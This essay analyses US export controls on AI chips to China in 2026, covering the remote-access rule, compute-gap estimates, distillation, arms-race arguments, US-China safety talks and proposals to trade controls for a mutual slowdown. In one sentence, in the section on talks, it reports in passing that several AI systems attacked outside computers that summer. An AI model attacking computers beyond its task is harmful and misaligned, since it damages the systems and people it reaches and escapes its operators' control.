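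BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and posts on shopping and social media sites. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though American companies can avoid this by reporting their shipments.

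The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the 30 per cent efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assumed, that many chips would take about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to combine them for one large training run.

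BIS will review applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many it approves. Nvidia has also tightened its own terms by setting a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota for overseas partners that rent out its chips, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026).

### What stricter enforcement could achieve

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares two American policies. Under the transactional one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through the big American cloud providers. Under the strict one, it enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The strict policy would double the compute gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12. Rhodium defines the gap as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including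 what they rent.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak | Gap in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Enforcement matters most if China's factories do poorly. In that case, the gap in 2030 is more than three times as large under the strict policy as under the transactional one. If the factories do well, the ratio between the two gaps is 5 to 3. At Amodei's rate of fourfold efficiency gains a year, the strict policy would add about eleven months of delay if the factories do poorly and about four if they do well. Rhodium considers an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two more likely than either, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree.

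### How far behind are Chinese models?

The Institute for Progress estimates that the best Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind the best American ones. At Amodei's rate, a 16-fold shortage of compute would put them two years behind, nearly four times as long. The lag may be growing. In November, Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and blamed it partly on the export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

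Other assessments show no gap. In August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated Chinese models "at parity" with those of the G7 countries and their partners, but called the G7 group dominant in chips and cloud computing. According to Caijing, Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models in many tests and beat them in some. These findings are compatible with a gap of several months, because a model can match its rivals on published tests and still trail them overall.

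Heim's forecast that China would match American models in 2025 was therefore too early if he meant the whole frontier, since a lag remained in late 2026. His reasoning has held up better, because Chinese companies have produced several excellent models with few chips. That may get harder as training runs grow. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors, and experts expect the largest runs could need millions by 2030, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. China's present stock could supply a run of GPT-4's size many times over, but a run that needed millions of chips would take up much of it.

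Distillation explains part of the small lag. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers pass on some of what the stronger model learned in expensive training, so the developer needs less compute. The Institute for Progress calls distillation one of the key factors in China's success. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale. China has rejected American accusations of this kind.

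Nobody has measured how many months distillation saves. Anthropic's estimate of a 12- to 24-month lead assumed both an end to distillation and tighter controls, so it does not separate their effects. A developer cannot start distilling a stronger model until it has access to that model, so distillation is better suited to staying close behind a leader than to overtaking it.

### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

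CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that the controls led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency. That drive began at least eight years before the controls on AI chips. According to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*, in 2014 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030 and backed it with a $26.1 billion fund.

But the effort did intensify after 2022. The government launched a third chip fund in May 2024, worth $47.5 billion, and Shanghai and other cities began requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese companies, according to the newsletter AI Central. By June 2026 Beijing had drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres running on 80 per cent domestic chips (James 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*). Huawei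 said in February that it now outsold Nvidia in China. It could hardly have done so without the restrictions on Nvidia, so the controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have had to win.

The ban on chip sales increases demand for Chinese chips, but controls on chipmaking equipment restrict their supply, and so far the second effect has been stronger. According to CFR, these American and allied equipment controls have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at the 7-nanometre generation. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

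The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that selling more American chips would do little to slow the Chinese chip industry, because Huawei cannot meet domestic demand even at peak production. American chips would therefore add to Chinese ones rather than replace them. Beijing's refusal of the H200 supports this view, since a government that rejects better chips to protect its own industry is unlikely to abandon that industry when Washington offers more.

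### Chips or money?

China would probably have less compute than the United States even without the controls. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found that private investment in Chinese AI lagged far behind American investment. According to a comment in the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, American companies spend four to five times as much as Chinese companies. If both sides could buy the same chips at the same prices, that difference would give the Americans four to five times as much new compute. The controls and everything else would then account for the remaining factor of roughly two in Forethought's ninefold figure for the American lead.

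Part of the difference in investment may itself be a result of the controls, because a Chinese company that cannot buy good chips has less reason to raise money for them. Buildings and power seem to be less of a constraint. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and over 24 in China. That gap is much smaller than the one in AI compute, although operators did not build all of this capacity for AI.

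Black-market prices are better evidence that the controls themselves have an effect. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch, and Downing reports that the price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million by November 2026. Buyers who pay such premiums have the money but cannot get enough chips at the ordinary price.

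## Do the controls feed an arms race with China?

Even if a chip shortage slowed China's AI developers, it could make a catastrophe more likely by convincing Chinese leaders that they had a race to win. People in the AI safety community have raised this objection to the controls since at least 2024, but they disagree about the remedy. Some want Washington to lift the controls, and others would trade them for an agreement. Zilan Qian objects mainly to calling the controls "AI safety".

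### Hostility and trust

In November 2024 a commission of the US Congress proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI at least as smart as humans. Larks (2024) shared the news in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI risk discuss policy. In the comments, Karthik Tadepalli argued that export controls are enough to start an arms race. Tadepalli called them "a declaration of hostility" that forces the US and Chinese economies apart, and said that countries that no longer depend on each other have less to lose from an arms race and more to gain. Another commenter, Habryka, found this too strong but agreed that the controls probably made a race worse.

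The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman can express the worry in numbers. If export controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but double enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level (its lead divided by enmity) drops from 0.5 to 0.375, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. The controls make AI safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Nobody knows how to measure enmity between governments, so the model cannot settle the dispute.

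Another forum user, alesziegler, makes a longer version of the argument in *alesziegler's quick takes*, defending the partial lifting of the controls. If superintelligence might be near, alesziegler argues, the world needs an international pause, and the rivalry between the United States and China is probably the main obstacle to one. Hostile steps, especially in AI, reduce the trust that a pause would require. On this view, the controls make sense only for someone who is very confident that American superintelligence would turn out well and less confident that Chinese superintelligence would. The writer considers the American political system better but calls that confidence "wholly unfounded".

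Supporters of the controls reply that negotiating a pause requires leverage first and trust later, because China has no reason to stop if it expects to win. They add that countries give up weapons as part of a treaty, not before they sign it. Because the controls have been in force since 2022, they argue, most of the diplomatic damage has already been done, and lifting them would not undo it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, likewise argues that a deal on AI requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

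Critics answer that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China, and that trust is scarcer. They also think trust can recover. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 the United States had granted China permanent normal trade relations. But when BIS eased its limits on the H200 chip in January 2026, Beijing told its companies not to buy it, and the concession earned no visible goodwill. The concession was small, though, and BIS tightened other rules ten months later.

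The same forum user makes a second argument, which doesn't depend on superintelligence. Governments have usually reserved trade restrictions this severe for pariah states such as Russia. A country that faces them without having attacked anyone has less to lose by becoming a pariah, and so less reason to avoid war. Supporters point out that countries routinely refuse to sell fighter jets, nuclear technology and satellite parts to states that are not pariahs. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an AI chip is more like a fighter jet or more like oil. BIS exempts chips for consumer applications, which makes the controls much narrower than an oil embargo.

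Charles Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen China's drive to develop AI because they deepen the dependence that motivates it. But China began its campaign for self-sufficiency in chips years before the controls, so the controls did not create that motive, though they may have intensified it.

### Should anyone call the controls "AI safety"?

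Qian objected to the label in the essay *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. According to *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply by an American who works on the controls, Qian described American researchers who told Chinese people about their export control work and assumed their listeners would approve. Qian argued that this confusion of safety with containment makes it harder to work with Chinese experts on other dangers. The American compares those experts' position to taking health advice from someone who has just stabbed you.

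The reply accepts much of this and attributes it to a gap in the researchers' reasoning. They argue that everyone wants to reduce the risk of human extinction, that the spread of powerful AI increases that risk, and that export controls limit the spread, so everyone should support the controls. But this argument leaves out who gets to keep the AI. The controls benefit those who have chips at the expense of those who don't. A Chinese researcher can agree that few people should hold dangerous technology without agreeing that those people should be Americans.

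The author still regards the controls as a safety measure, and thinks containment and cooperation can coexist if different organisations pursue them. RAND can work on export controls while METR, which tests AI models, talks to Chinese developers. In government, the two jobs are no longer separate. The US Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the November rule on remote access, according to Rhodium Group. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, is also the official who has presented the new AI dialogue with China to the public.

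Qian is more persuasive about the wording. BIS justified the original controls on military and human rights grounds and attached no safety conditions to American buyers, so a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that they were not safety policy. Whether the controls reduce the danger is a separate question, since renaming them would not change their effect.

### Who benefits from talk of a race?

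Some critics suspect that talk of a race is partly a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the military suppliers Palantir and Scale AI cited the threat from China to argue for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The contracts show that the companies had a motive to exaggerate, but not that their warnings were false or won them the business.

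In the 2024 forum discussion that Larks started, one commenter compared the congressional commission's proposal to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The commenter saw very little evidence that China was racing to build AI as capable as people. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Silicon Valley's leaders often say China leaves them no choice but to race, although the strongest pressure on them seems to come from one another.

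The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* extends this criticism to the theory behind the controls. It names compute governance as one of the two main origins of American controls on AI technology, and links them to a belief that whoever first builds human-level AI will win everything. This overstates the theorists' influence on the original decision, for which BIS gave military reasons sixteen months before Sastry and colleagues published their paper. Their ideas fit the later rules better, particularly the Diffusion Rule.

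Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. Denying those competitors chips would help Anthropic even if it did nothing for safety. But Amodei also wants laws that would restrain Anthropic itself, and a company that cared only about its market share would have little reason to ask for them.

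Opponents of tighter controls have money at stake too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, argued that tighter controls would only hasten Chinese self-reliance, a view that suited Nvidia's interest in selling to China. According to Rhodium, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, presented Huang's resignation as a victory for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. The commercial interests on both sides are a reason to check each side's evidence, but not to reject its conclusions.

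### How has Beijing responded?

Amodei's September essay was easy for Beijing to attack because it asked for both slower AI development and tighter controls on China. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", treating one executive's essay as evidence of national policy. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang pointed to a real tension in the essay. He said Amodei accepts that slowing AI development will eventually need China's cooperation, yet openly tries to slow China down and widen the American lead. Both comments appeared in the state-run *Global Times*, so they are a better guide to the official line than to what Chinese leaders privately believe.

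Chinese officials were suspicious of safety talks even before the essay. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, had warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

The ministries objected more strongly in November, when BIS restricted remote access. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion that went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Beijing has carried out such threats before. In 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products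 need, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

### Talks under tighter controls

The two governments nevertheless made more progress on AI safety that autumn than they had for some time. Thorbecke writes that official contacts on the subject had stopped for two years. In September, negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the United States also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

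BIS announced the remote-access rule on 16 November, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

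Export controls, even recently tightened ones, do not rule out talks on AI safety. It is much harder to tell whether the controls helped or hindered the talks. Supporters can argue that pressure pushed Beijing into them. Critics can answer that the dialogue resumed after BIS had relaxed the H200 rules, and that it might have gone further without the controls. Other causes are at least as plausible. Several AI systems had attacked outside computers that summer, and prominent people in technology and politics were calling for stricter rules. The two leaders also had a trade truce to protect.

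None of the agreements limits how capable an AI system either country may build. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. This resembles a future that alesziegler considered likely, in which the race continues under a few rules, such as a mutual ban on autonomous weapons. Neither government has yet proposed the alternative, a common ceiling on capabilities.

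### Trading the controls for a deal

Two legal and philosophical scholars, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, think the controls could help bring about a mutual slowdown. After DeepSeek's success, they argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that Chinese progress made collaboration the rational response. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), they added a threat to this case for cooperation. They argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to throttle Chinese AI if China refuses a mutual deal.

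An example with invented numbers illustrates why the threat might matter. Suppose China values a race under present conditions at 60, an equal deal at 50, and a deal that fixes it in second place at 20. It will refuse both deals and keep racing. Now suppose Washington can credibly threaten to cut off most of China's smuggled and rented chips, and that China values the resulting race at only 40. The equal deal is now China's best option, but China would still rather race than accept second place.

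China would gain little by signing a deal if the United States kept throttling it afterwards, so Washington would have to pair its threat with an offer to relax the controls. Because China is behind, Washington would also have to restrain American developers to make the two sides equal. That could mean stopping until China catches up, or cutting American capabilities back to the Chinese level. As alesziegler points out, either course would require the United States to trust the Chinese government a great deal. Amodei would use a lead to give developers at home time to be cautious, whereas this proposal asks the United States to give the lead up.

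The critics' best point is that the better the controls work, the more the United States gives up by accepting an equal deal. Suppose it values an equal deal at 50, a race against China today at 40, and a race against a China slowed by chip controls at 60. It would accept the deal today, but after carrying out a threat to impose controls, it would rather keep racing. Chip controls are therefore more useful for getting a deal as a threat than as a permanent policy. The same forum user wonders whether this is why the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

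The United States must also offer something China wants. China's refusal of the H200 suggests that offering second-best chips would gain the United States little in return. Its anger at the remote-access rule suggests that offering rented access to the best chips might gain more, at least until Chinese factories can produce good substitutes.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips give Washington much to bargain with. Developers can improve models with better algorithms as well as more hardware, smugglers evade the rules, and AI's economic benefits depend on how widely people use it, not only on who has the best model. It cites DeepSeek's success as an example. The small gap between the best Chinese and American models supports this view. But Chinese buyers still pay steep premiums for smuggled chips, so the controls withhold something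 valuable, even if its value declines over time.

Using safety measures as bargaining tools at all also carries a risk. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that governments damage the long-term credibility of export controls when they negotiate them as part of trade deals. If Washington relaxes a rule in return for coal purchases, for example, Beijing has reason to doubt that the rule was ever about security. Similarly, Thorbecke wants AI safety talks kept separate from the economic contest because a trade dispute could otherwise end them. An exchange of chips for pacing would be easier to defend because both halves concern AI, but the officials negotiating it would probably be handling tariffs at the same time.

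### Rules that bind both countries

Export controls restrict China but not American developers. Several proposals would replace or supplement them with limits on both countries. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with domestic rules on how American companies allocate their compute, then expanding them into an international system as early as feasible. PauseAI, an activist group that wants to halt frontier development, primarily seeks a treaty that China would also sign, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

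Chatham House's alternative is less even-handed. It would combine thresholds on training compute with restrictions on who can use advanced models and who can reach them through the cloud. The United States and its allies would run these controls together, and China would remain a target. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests a compromise in which the United States stops selling chips to China but gives Chinese companies broad access to American cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous work. It predicts that Beijing will find this condescending. BIS has since moved in the opposite direction by restricting rentals.

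A treaty would need much better information than export licensing provides. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains why a slowdown by one country alone fails and surveys ways each could check on the other, some of which need the other's cooperation. The features that make chips easy to control would also help inspectors. But inspectors would have to visit American sites as well as Chinese ones, so American companies would have to let them in.

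Smuggling would make chips harder to count, because American inspectors could not assume that the data centres China declared held all the smuggled chips. Beijing could order the owners of these chips to register them, but Washington would have little way of knowing how many had complied.
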